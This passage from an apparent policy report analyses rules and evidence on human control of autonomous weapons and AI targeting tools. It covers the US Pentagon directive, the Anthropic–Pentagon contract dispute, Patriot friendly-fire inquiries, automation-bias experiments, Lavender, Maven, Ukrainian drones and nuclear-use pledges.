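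Formal development begins only after engineers have completed a preliminary design, so research and early prototypes need no senior approval. Fielding means making a weapon available for operational use, which includes sending a prototype to war but not tests or exercises.

| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design allows appropriate levels of it | Demonstrations confirm that the controls, training and tactics allow it |
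| Time and area | The weapon will stay within the limits its users intend, or else stop or ask an operator | No separate item |
| People and objects that are not targets | The design and the plan for using the weapon account for the risk to them | No separate item |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests, including possible enemy action | Tests have assessed the weapon under those conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly |
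| Failures | The design minimises their probability and consequences | Safeguards are in place, and someone monitors changes in surroundings, data and use |
| Operators | No separate item | Trained operators can understand the weapon's status and switch its functions on and off |
| Law | Preliminary legal review | Completed legal review |

The limits on time and area still apply at the second stage, because the directive's general policy requires tests to give sufficient confidence that every weapon will keep to them. Testers must also look for unanticipated behaviour and check that later software changes have not weakened critical safety features.

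The directive sets no acceptable error rate. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", which it distinguishes from achieving the lowest possible risk. An army could always achieve the lowest risk by never firing. In the earlier example of software searching for lorries, the directive does not establish whether three expected mistakes per mission would be acceptable, or 0.3. It assigns oversight of minimum standards of risk and reliability to the under secretary for research and engineering. This approach is sensible for a policy that covers both ship defences and attack drones, but outsiders cannot tell from the directive how safe a weapon must be.

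An approval covers only the weapon that the reviewers considered. The department must repeat both reviews if a new version differs substantially in its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or the countermeasures it is likely to face. For example, an army that wanted its radar-hunting munition to attack lorries would need both reviews again. If it only added the signal of one more radar, the original approval would probably still hold. This is a strength of the procedure, because a small change to software can make a well-tested weapon behave in unfamiliar ways.

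### The waiver, and a review nobody had used

In cases of "urgent military need", any of the four senior officials may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review. The directive does not define the phrase or limit how long a waiver lasts. A waiver does not lift the duties to test the weapon, complete a legal review and design for appropriate human judgment, which appear elsewhere in the directive. But it removes the check by officials outside the service that wants the weapon, who might notice if those duties had been carried out badly.

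Human Rights Watch (2023) urged the Pentagon to limit its use of waivers and make its reviews transparent. The defence law for the 2026 fiscal year partly addresses these recommendations, since it requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver, according to the Congressional Research Service.

For about a decade, no part of the Pentagon triggered the directive's full review, so there was nothing to waive. Michael Horowitz, who co-wrote the 2015 paper on meaningful human control and later ran the Pentagon office responsible for the directive, confirmed this at a conference in 2022, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*. Perhaps nobody had proposed a weapon that needed the review. Or programme managers may have kept their designs within the exemptions to avoid a slow process with an uncertain result. If so, the directive restrained them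 without rejecting any weapon, but the public record is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

Less is publicly known about the period since then. A Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon. The Congressional Research Service wrote that, as of March 2026, senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States was developing lethal autonomous weapons. Some members of Congress may know more, because a law passed for the 2025 fiscal year requires annual reports to the defence committees through 2029 on the approval and deployment of these weapons.

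### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

Every weapon the directive covers, including the exempt ones, must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The United States explained in a 2018 government paper, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, that "appropriate" is a flexible term because no single level of judgment suits every situation. The right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions within the same weapon.

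The Congressional Research Service describes judgment in this sense as human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, which is broader than manual control and does not require it. A commander might study the radar-hunting munition's test results, check an area for civilians and release the munition there for two hours. That could be enough judgment, even though nobody would choose which radar it destroyed.

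The directive therefore does not require a human in the loop, meaning a person who approves each engagement. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that engages targets without further intervention by an operator, so requiring a person to approve every engagement would rule out the very weapons that senior officials are meant to review. When the revision came out, Horowitz told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023).

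Officials still describe the directive differently. In June 2026 a defence official told NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop". The phrase "in the loop" does not appear in the directive. The official may have meant only that a person always decides to use the weapon and remains responsible for it, since the same statement placed responsibility on the operator and the chain of command. By that standard, the crew that lays a minefield is also in the loop. In the usual sense of the phrase, the statement is wrong, and it could lead voters and legislators to believe that a prohibition exists.

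There is a good case for the flexible standard, since no single rule would suit both a drone over a town and a ship's missile defences. But it can be criticised as vague, just as "meaningful human control" can. The directive deals with this better than most definitions because it requires three senior people to commit to an answer. However, they do not have to publish their answer or their reasons, so the standard cannot develop in public as a legal standard does through court decisions.

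### "Any lawful use" and the Anthropic dispute

In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, ordered a new policy requiring AI suppliers to allow the military "any lawful use" of their models. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) adds that the order implied a reassessment of the department's earlier restraints. American law does not ban autonomous weapons, so "any lawful use" includes them.

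Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, had a stricter threshold. It rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. In February and March, the Pentagon responded with what the Arms Control Association called unprecedented coercive actions. The Pentagon also designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers it considers a danger to security.

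The government has a serious argument that elected leaders and their commanders, unlike a company, answer for the use of force. A supplier that can restrict a lawful operation or change a model that soldiers depend on therefore holds some military power without a public mandate. This argument applies whether or not the company's limits are wise.

On the other side, a developer may know better than its customers how its model fails, and a model can be too unreliable for a lawful use. Companies also normally decide what they will sell and on what terms, and a government that dislikes the terms can buy from someone else. This makes a supplier's threshold a weak general safeguard, since it binds only that supplier's products and a competitor can offer the same service without it.

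The dispute is also relevant to the claim that a human is always in the loop. If that were true, a ban on fully autonomous weapons would not have restricted anything the Pentagon was doing at the time. The department's refusal to accept one suggests that it values the freedom to build them, but does not prove that it had plans to do so, because a government might reject any supplier's veto on principle.

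Courts have split over the government's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026) in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*. Anthropic sought a rehearing on 13 October, The Next Web (2026) reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*. The September ruling still stood in mid-November.

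### The order to revise the directive

On 5 June President Trump extended the government's position in the Anthropic dispute to all suppliers. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system on which American personnel depend, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law allows, agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year.

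The same memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered a yearly review of it. According to CSIS, this is the directive's first fixed revision cycle. The revisions are meant to keep up with AI while ensuring that the systems respect the chain of command. The memorandum also directs agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but does not specify whether the senior review is one of them.

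The memorandum neither mentions the requirement of human judgment nor orders the Pentagon to drop it. It calls for AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and defines a system as controllable if people can monitor its performance and correct it when necessary. An army could arguably meet that definition by studying a drone's mistakes after a mission and reprogramming it before the next one. The 2023 directive is stricter because a weapon that cannot keep to its users' limits must stop or consult an operator during the engagement. The first thing to check in any new version of the directive is whether it keeps that clause.

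Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and Marine veteran, objected in a letter to Hegseth a week after the memorandum. Gallego (2026) questioned whether 90 days was enough time to analyse the risks, and warned that weaker safeguards could lead to accidental attacks on American troops, allied forces or civilians in host countries. He also argued that a host government might close its bases or airspace to American forces after such an accident, so an enemy would have a reason to cause one by manipulating a weapon that the Pentagon had fielded too quickly.

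Gallego asked whether the Pentagon had assessed that danger and how often it briefed allies about autonomous weapons in or passing through their territory. He also asked whether its new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group had staff dedicated to preventing civilian harm. He requested answers by 26 June. He had received none when NOTUS interviewed him about a week after he sent the letter. In the letter, he presents careful testing as a way to keep American power abroad, an argument that even a commander who cares little about arms control could accept.

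Horowitz was less worried about the revision. He told NOTUS that he trusted the military to prioritise reliability in the weapons it fields. This is partly reasonable, because soldiers do not want to stand near a weapon that might attack them. But that incentive is weaker when the likely victims are foreign civilians, and it does not determine how much a person should decide. Horowitz still wanted Congress to write the human role in decisions about force into law.

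Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argued for updating the Pentagon's definitions rather than starting again. A modest update would have the practical advantage of keeping categories that programme managers, testers and allied governments already know. But it would have to deal with target-recommendation software, or leave one of the military's main uses of AI outside the policy.

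### What the Senate committee proposed

The Senate committee's version of the annual defence bill would turn some of this policy into law. According to NOTUS, it would forbid the military from using AI to decide whether to use a nuclear weapon, to track constitutionally protected groups or individuals in the United States, or to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment". For fully autonomous weapons, the bill would write some of the directive's testing rules into law and require the Pentagon to report incidents and share its safety tests with Congress. As of June, the bill had not reached the Senate floor.

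The clause on planning attacks may be the most significant, because it would cover decision-support software that the directive leaves out. But it borrows the Pentagon's flexible phrase without defining it. The department could no longer delete the requirement, but it could still decide that a brief glance at a list of targets was appropriate. The duties to report incidents and share test results are less ambitious but probably more useful. A committee that saw the same kind of error in several reports could ask why the reviewers had approved the weapon.

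Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat behind some of the provisions, argued that the law was not keeping pace with AI. Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, warned that any policy might be out of date six months later. His warning is a good reason to leave technical standards out of the statute, but a weak reason to leave out the basic division of responsibility between people and machines, which need not change with each new model.

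### Targeting doctrine and the new command

The Pentagon has also revised its doctrine on choosing targets, according to Life.ru's *Пентагон доверит ИИ выбор целей для ударов в будущих войнах* (2026), a Russian news report summarising a Bloomberg article based on internal documents. The report states that AI will have a larger role in the process, which could mean anything from sorting photographs to recommending strikes. Its headline makes the stronger claim that the Pentagon will entrust the choice of targets to AI. The report is weak evidence because it is a second-hand account from a state-supported outlet.

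The concern behind the report is better documented. At a congressional hearing on 16 September, witnesses warned that human approval may not ensure control when AI both recommends the targets and leaves less time to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). If an officer approves every strike, no weapon counts as autonomous under the directive, yet the officer may still have little influence over what the military attacks.

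Two weeks later, on 30 September, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command in a speech (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). It would be the military's twelfth combatant command, according to *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'* (Peniston, 2026). Combatant commands run operations, while the army, navy and other services recruit, train and buy equipment. The new command would also have "service-like authorities" to speed up the adoption of drones and robots across the armed forces.

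*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports the timetable in a memo of 30 November. The Pentagon plans to consult Congress about the command's powers by the end of December, nominate a commander by 7 January 2027 and reach an initial operational capability by 1 October 2027. Congress must authorise a new combatant command by law, but according to the memo, the defense secretary can delegate powers he already has if the legislation does not pass.

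The new command may bring less change than its name suggests. Its stated mission is to build and sustain affordable "unmanned capabilities" on a large scale. Many of those could be remotely piloted or semi-autonomous, so they would need no senior review. The 2023 directive would apply to the rest, because it covers every part of the department. The three reviewers would be outside the command, which is important if one organisation is to develop these weapons quickly and perhaps use them as well. A one-year deadline will put pressure on a procedure with two separate reviews. If the Pentagon begins to treat that deadline as an urgent military need, the waiver notices to Congress should show it.

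### How far the policy binds its authors

The directive binds most people in the department. A programme manager cannot lawfully ignore an order from the deputy secretary, and a commander who used an unapproved weapon would risk their career. The policy has also lasted. The Obama administration issued it, the first Trump administration updated it in 2017, and the Biden administration revised it in 2023 without making what Horowitz called a "major policy change". That revision lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24 but imposed no major new limits, according to experts and advocates interviewed by Breaking Defense. Part of the reason the policy has lasted may be that nobody had triggered its full review by 2022, so it had not yet blocked a weapon that a general badly wanted.

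The directive constrains the most senior officials much less. The deputy secretary can waive the review, the secretary can rewrite the directive, and the president can order a new one, as Trump did in one paragraph of a memorandum. The memorandum also states that it creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government in court. The directive applies only to the Department of Defense. Human Rights Watch pointed out in 2023 that it does not cover the CIA, which has taken an active part in the use of armed drones, or law enforcement and border control.

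If the Pentagon withdrew the directive, international humanitarian law would still forbid indiscriminate attacks, and other departmental rules would still require legal reviews of new weapons. But withdrawal would end the requirements that go beyond the law and make the policy a form of restraint, including the senior approvals and the duty to design every weapon for appropriate human judgment.

Congress has made a quiet withdrawal harder. A law for the 2024 fiscal year requires the secretary to notify the defence committees of any change to the directive within 30 days and explain the reasons. If the Pentagon met its 3 September deadline, the committees should have had that explanation by early October, even if the public has not seen the text. The committees cannot veto a change, so members who disliked it would need to pass another law to reverse it.

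## How human control performs in combat

The American directive and the 2026 UN text both rely on people to exercise judgment over weapons, but neither can ensure that people judge well. Evidence of how well they judge comes from accident inquiries, experiments and wartime reporting. The inquiries are the most detailed, but the best of them concern the 2003 Iraq war. Reporting on recent wars covers newer technology, though much of it relies on anonymous sources.

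### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three aircrew. Patriot can operate in an in-the-loop mode or an automatic, on-the-loop mode, so its record is evidence about both kinds of control.

The first aircraft hit was a British Tornado, on 22 March 2003. It was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a battery's radar display showed the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, flying straight at the battery's crew. The battery's equipment queried the Tornado's friend-or-foe transponder and got no reply. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide, and fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

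The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), found that the battery's crew had obeyed the rules, but it found faults almost everywhere else. The software's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles covered many types available worldwide, although the crew needed to recognise only those Iraq might have. The Tornado's transponder had failed, probably through a loss of power that the cockpit did not display. The battery lacked the codes for a second identification method. Its communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery. Instructors had taught the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

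The American investigators criticized the system less than the British did. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a US military news story, reports that they attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder and found that the crew had followed procedures. Both accounts can be true, but the British one is more useful. A person decided to fire on the Tornado, but the software, the training and the missing radio had left that person very little reason not to.

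After this accident, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. They kept the launchers on standby but left the software in automatic mode. According to *Patriot Wars* (2017) by John Hawley, a US Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, radar interference in April produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. Because the software was still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor switched on its own seeker to search for the missile and found a US Navy F/A-18.

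An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. US Central Command concluded that operators at two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). Any of the three groups could have caught the error, but to the extent that they relied on the same false track, they were not independent checks.

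#### Rare targets and frequent friends

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, blamed the accidents on poor identification equipment, weak data links between air defence systems, and a largely automatic operating protocol. It was puzzled that nobody had fixed the identification equipment, which had also performed badly in training exercises. It counted a third accident, in which the crew of an American aircraft mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it.

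The Board's figures show why an accurate system can still be dangerous. During the 30 days of the campaign, coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties and Patriot engaged nine real ballistic missiles, at least eight of them successfully. Patriot also shot down two friendly aircraft, or one for every 20,500 sorties. Counted together with the nine missiles, though, those aircraft made up 2 of 11 targets, or about 18 per cent. An operator who saw a threat on the screen therefore had much more reason to doubt it than the error rate per flight would suggest.

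Patriot's designers took the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system meant to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where friendly aircraft do not fly. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use that mode. Crews began using it against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991, and according to Hawley, the Army then became complacent. He warned of the danger in an unpublished 1992 paper. After the 2003 accidents, an Army investigator told him that he had predicted everything that happened.

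#### The limits of supervision

Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, described the operator's job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley argues that people are bad at this kind of work because they lose vigilance when nothing happens and need time to understand a situation that a machine has been handling. In his view, an automated weapon with a badly trained crew is in practice a fully automated weapon. He adds that officials often considered the Pentagon's older requirement of "positive human control" met if somebody was sitting at the console.

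The Defense Science Board recommended more operator control. Hawley's evidence suggests this would help only if operators also had better information and much more practice. The Army started teaching crews to question the system's classifications, but by 2017 it had not lengthened their training much, and similar errors still occurred in tests.

The Air Force's simpler remedy was to take away the Patriot batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence. They did not fire again in that campaign. Luckily, Iraq launched no more ballistic missiles that Patriot needed to stop, so nobody found out what harm the restriction would have done. Hawley notes that such missiles often leave too little time to ask for permission to fire, and he supports a high degree of automation against large salvos.

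### Experiments on machine advice

The Patriot crews trusted a machine that was wrong, an example of automation bias. The opposite mistake is algorithm aversion, rejecting a machine's advice even though it is more reliable than one's own judgment. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output. A rule telling operators to be more sceptical of the system would have made that error more likely.

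The largest experiment, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an enemy's. After five practice rounds, they completed ten more in which some of the aircraft's features were hidden and they had 10 or 7 seconds to identify it. In most of these rounds, they gave an initial answer, received a recommendation attributed to either an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the recommendation was right.

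The chance of switching after AI advice was 20 per cent among people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent among those with a moderate background, and 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the peak to overconfidence among people who know a little about a subject. The differences are modest, and switching was sometimes right because some of the advice was correct. The experiment therefore provides stronger evidence that experience affects how readily people defer to AI than that it improves their choices.

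#### Cadets and serving soldiers

Kahn and colleagues later gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 university-educated people of similar age from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the AI's advice against the picture, the cadets had an adjusted 8.3 per cent chance of following wrong advice, compared with 18.2 per cent for the survey group.

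That is encouraging, but the study cannot show that military training was the cause. The cadets also knew more about AI and took the test in 2025, three years after the public did. Adjusting statistically for AI knowledge and practice scores helps, but it can't remove every difference between the groups.

The study's finding on algorithm aversion is weaker. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 per cent of the easier AI rounds, almost the same as the public's 45.1 per cent. But only about half of those rounds contained correct advice, so the cadets must have kept their first answer in nearly nine-tenths of the rounds where the advice was correct. Many of those first answers were probably already right. The researchers acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

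*Black Box Warfare* (2026), an article in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, reports two experiments with 2,015 serving Israeli military personnel, using a replica of a real targeting system. Participants showed strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. Explaining the AI's recommendations reduced the aversion and, according to the abstract, led to more thoughtful evaluation.

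This is the most relevant of the experiments because of its participants and its realism. It is evidence against the assumption that soldiers will approve whatever a computer suggests. But soldiers may behave differently when they know researchers are studying them, as a reader objected when the security expert Bruce Schneier posted the abstract in *AI for Military Support* (2026). Soldiers may also behave differently after weeks of war, with a commander demanding more targets.

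#### When people follow bad advice

Other experiments have produced seemingly contradictory results. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, showed 135 people a rapid series of images marked as containing enemies or civilians. The participants then had to remember how one of the images had been marked, and a robot gave a random opinion. Although the robot had told participants that it could be wrong, they reversed their answer 58.3 per cent of the time when it disagreed, and their accuracy fell from 72.1 to 53.8 per cent.

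*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by the Australian researchers Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, found no such effect. The researchers asked 81 officer cadets to watch short films of a person approaching friendly troops and decide whether to shoot. Some films carried labels that imitated AI object recognition, for instance by identifying what the person was holding. The cadets had been warned that labels could be wrong. Neither correct nor incorrect labels made a statistically significant difference. The sample was small enough to miss a moderate effect, but it would probably have revealed swings as large as those in Holbrook's experiment.

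The most likely explanation is that the Australian cadets could see the weapon or the camera, whereas Holbrook's participants had only an uncertain memory to rely on. People seem to defer most when they cannot easily check the advice, which is also when they most need to. The Patriot crews could not easily check it either, because they saw only a symbol on a screen and never the aircraft.

Expertise reduces overreliance on machine advice but does not eliminate it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with what they believed was AI advice. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the advice was wrong, very experienced radiologists' accuracy dropped from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent, and inexperienced radiologists' from 79.7 to 19.8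 per cent. A targeting officer may also receive many good recommendations before a bad one, though war differs from medicine.

The Israeli study does not fit this explanation neatly, because the soldiers were wary even though intelligence on a target is hard to check. Perhaps the prospect of killing civilians made them careful. If so, soldiers may lose some of that caution in an army that treats high civilian casualties as routine.

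### Lavender and the war in Gaza

Lavender is an Israeli decision-support system, software whose recommendations a person can accept or reject. It processes intelligence on people suspected of belonging to armed groups. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published an account of it in +972 Magazine, based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said that Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war that began in October 2023, and that officers often spent about 20 seconds on a target, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. They also said that a manual check of a sample had found the system wrong in about 10 per cent of cases.

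The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict who was one, and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said that analysts had to examine each target independently. An article in *JUSTICE*, a journal published by an association of Jewish lawyers, likewise says that the military's procedures include safeguards and promote critical use of such systems.

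Kahn and colleagues accept that Israel used Lavender to generate recommendations, but think reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong. Citing a December 2024 Washington Post investigation, they attribute the results to the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept. Neither written procedures nor anonymous testimony can settle how officers behaved. Records of how long reviews took and how many recommendations officers rejected would come much closer to settling it.

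If the reported error rate of 10 per cent is right, the list of 37,000 people contained about 3,700 mistakes. Israel did not attack everyone on the list, so this is not a count of people killed. At the reported 20 seconds per name, one officer could review the whole list in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts. A review that quick could catch a woman's name on a list of men, but would be unlikely to catch a policeman or a relative whose phone habits resembled a fighter's.

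Debate about the seconds spent reviewing each case can distract from the choice of threshold, which matters at least as much. A system of this kind gives people scores, and anyone who scores above the threshold becomes a possible target. Lowering it adds the least certain identifications to the list. The commander who sets it may affect more lives than any officer who reviews individual cases. If Kahn and colleagues are right, people did control Lavender, but at a higher level than case review, and the error rate was partly a result of policy.

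### AI-assisted targeting in the war with Iran

In its 2026 war against Iran, the United States used the Maven Smart System, decision-support software that combines data from many sources and uses computer vision to help identify targets. Kahn and colleagues, citing a Bloomberg report of 5 March, write that US Central Command used it extensively to get information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. They call such software a key part of how American forces attacked thousands of targets in a short time.

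Maven also reduces the number of people involved. Before the war, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it with about 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000. Many of the people no longer needed would have been doing routine work that software does better, but some could have noticed that a building on the target list had changed its use.

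The reports establish that Maven was important and fast, but they contain much less information about whether officers exercised judgment. To assess this, an outsider would need to know how often commanders rejected a recommendation, what evidence they saw, and how many strikes hit the wrong target. A mistaken strike would not by itself show that the software was at fault, since the cause could be outdated intelligence or a human error that the software passed on.

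Speed could increase the harm even if officers reviewed every target properly. A Carnegie Endowment essay (2026) separates the effect of these systems on people's responses from their effect on the scale and pace of attacks, including attacks on lawful targets. Suppose 2 per cent of strikes hit the wrong place whether or not an army uses AI. An army that makes 100 strikes in a week will make about two such mistakes, while one that makes 2,000 will make about 40, leaving hospitals and rescue workers with twenty times as much to deal with.

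### Jamming and drones in Ukraine

In Ukraine, unreliable radio links put pressure on human control. The pilot of a small attack drone steers by video and needs a working connection until impact. The connection is weakest at the end of the flight, because the drone drops behind hills and buildings that block the signal and approaches vehicles that may carry jammers. If the link fails a few hundred metres short of the target, the pilot usually loses the drone.

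Both sides have therefore worked on software for the final approach. The pilot selects a vehicle on the screen while the link still works, and the software then keeps the vehicle in the camera's view and steers towards it. Under the American definition this is a semi-autonomous weapon, because a person has chosen the specific target. But once the link fails, the pilot can no longer call off the attack, for example if the crew climb out with their hands up in the last few seconds.

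Jamming can also cut the link before the pilot has found a target. To be useful then, the drone must search by itself, which makes it an autonomous weapon that people can control only through the limits they set before launch. Both armies also counter jamming without autonomy, by flying drones that trail a fibre-optic cable. Jammers cannot block the cable, so the pilot stays in control to the end, but it limits range and can snag or break.

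The best-known estimate of the software's effect comes from Kateryna Bondar of the think tank CSIS. In March 2025 she put the success rate of manually piloted drones at 10 to 20 per cent, and that of drones with autonomous navigation at 70 to 80 per cent. At those rates, an army would need an average of five to ten manually piloted drones for one hit, but fewer than two with the software, which helps explain why soldiers want it. However, the estimate does not come from a controlled trial, and manufacturers have an interest in high numbers.

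Deployment was slower than the publicity suggested, at least in mid-2025. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, titled its June 2025 survey of Russian and Ukrainian efforts *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*. That survey is now 18 months old, and the software may have spread since.

Even a reliable hit rate would be a poor measure of the quality of human control, because it measures how often a drone reaches the object it is chasing. A strike on a civilian van counts as a hit unless somebody inspects the wreck and corrects the record.

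### The Kargu-2 in Libya

A 2020 attack in Libya is often described as the first on people by an autonomous weapon. In March 2021 a United Nations panel of experts reported that forces of the Tripoli government had used weapons such as the Kargu-2 a year earlier against the retreating troops of Khalifa Haftar, a rival commander. The Kargu-2 is a small loitering munition made by the Turkish company STM. The panel wrote that the weapons were programmed to attack without a data connection to an operator.

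In its report, the panel did not explain how it knew which mode the weapons were in, and it did not identify anyone killed by a Kargu-2 operating alone. STM's chief executive later said that the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed the button. STM had an interest in denying an autonomous attack, but its denial is no weaker as evidence than the panel's brief assertion. The Kargu-2's presence in Libya is well supported, but an autonomous attack there, though possible, is unproven. Wreckage would not show whether one occurred, because the same drone can fly in either mode.

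### Whether weapon thresholds miss decision-support systems

The largest of these cases, by number of targets, involve decision-support systems, which most thresholds for autonomous weapons do not cover. If an officer approves a target and a pilot then bombs it, the strike falls outside both the American definition and the Geneva description, even if the officer took only 20 seconds to approve the target.

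By contrast, the radar-hunting munition from earlier sections counts as autonomous under both thresholds, even if its commander spent an hour checking the area before releasing it. The thresholds depend on the stage at which a person acts. Lawyers can establish this more easily than how well the person understood the decision, but it is a poor guide to how much control the person had.

Governments recognise the problem of automation bias. The American-led Political Declaration calls on states to train personnel to mitigate it, and the GGE's draft of May 2025 called for measures to detect and correct it. But the GGE's mandate covers only autonomous weapons, so its text would not apply to the person most exposed to the bias, an officer who approves a list of recommended targets for an ordinary aircraft.

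There are reasons not to simply extend the weapons rules to all such software. Ukraine's Delta and Kropyva systems, for example, combine sensor data and help units see where the enemy is. An army could not put every update to a digital map through two senior reviews. In addition, IHL already applies to the officer who approves a strike, and that officer is easier to identify than the person responsible for an autonomous weapon's choice.

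Those objections count against a broad extension but not a narrow one. A rule could cover only software that nominates particular people or objects for attack, including Lavender and parts of Maven but not maps or logistics. It could require a legal review of the score at which a person becomes a target, since no individual officer can correct that threshold case by case. The Senate committee's clause on planning attacks is a partial step toward such a rule.

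### The forms of control that work

Politicians most often promise that a person will approve each strike, but this form of control has the weakest evidence behind it. A person decided on the launch that killed the Tornado's crew. Approval can work when the person has a separate source of information and enough time to use it, as the Australian cadets did, but otherwise it is mostly a formality.

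Limits set in advance have stronger evidence behind them because they do not depend on anyone's vigilance. Narrower criteria for identifying Iraqi missiles might have saved the Tornado without requiring anything more of the Patriot crew in the one minute they had to decide. Preset limits can also constrain a drone that has lost its link to its operator. But someone has to get the limits right before the fighting starts and revise them when the enemy adapts.

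A second opinion helps if it is based on different evidence. The British inquiry thought that a crew with a wider view of the airspace would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly. Adding another officer who looks at the same screen would be less effective, despite the higher cost.

Commanders can also limit the pace. If officers spent ten minutes on each of the 37,000 names attributed to Lavender, the whole list would take about 6,200 hours, or under six weeks for twenty officers working eight hours a day. Some names would need much longer, and an army under fire may feel that it cannot wait, but haste in such a review seems to be as much a staffing choice as a military necessity. In missile defence, however, the enemy sets the pace, and automatic fire within strict limits is often safer.

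Training should include false alarms, since the British inquiry found that the Patriot crew's training had not focused on them. An army could also test its reviewers on the job by inserting recommendations it knows to be wrong, with a safeguard to stop any real strike. It cannot judge officers by their approval rates alone. If software is wrong one time in ten, an officer who rejects all the wrong recommendations and no others will approve 90 per cent of the total. An officer who rejects one in ten at random will approve the same share, including about 90 of every 100 wrong targets.

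## Pledges to keep humans in nuclear decisions

Several nuclear powers have declared that a person, not a machine, must decide to use nuclear weapons. This threshold is simpler than anything the GGE agreed on autonomous weapons. It is easier to state than a rule for thousands of separate drone strikes because very few people can order a nuclear launch. The declarations differ in how much of the work before and after that order they cover.

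### The wording of the pledges

*Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), a working paper by France, the United Kingdom and the United States for a conference reviewing the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, has the broadest wording. The three governments promised to keep "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use, and described this as long-standing policy. "Informing" extends the pledge to the warnings and assessments that reach a leader, and "executing" to the officers who carry out the order. But the governments did not define which actions are critical, and "involvement" is broad enough to include an officer who forwards a computer's assessment without reading it.

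The paper is a statement of policy, not a treaty, and it gives other countries no means of checking compliance. In its Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022, the United States repeated the promise and applied it to presidential decisions to begin or end nuclear use.

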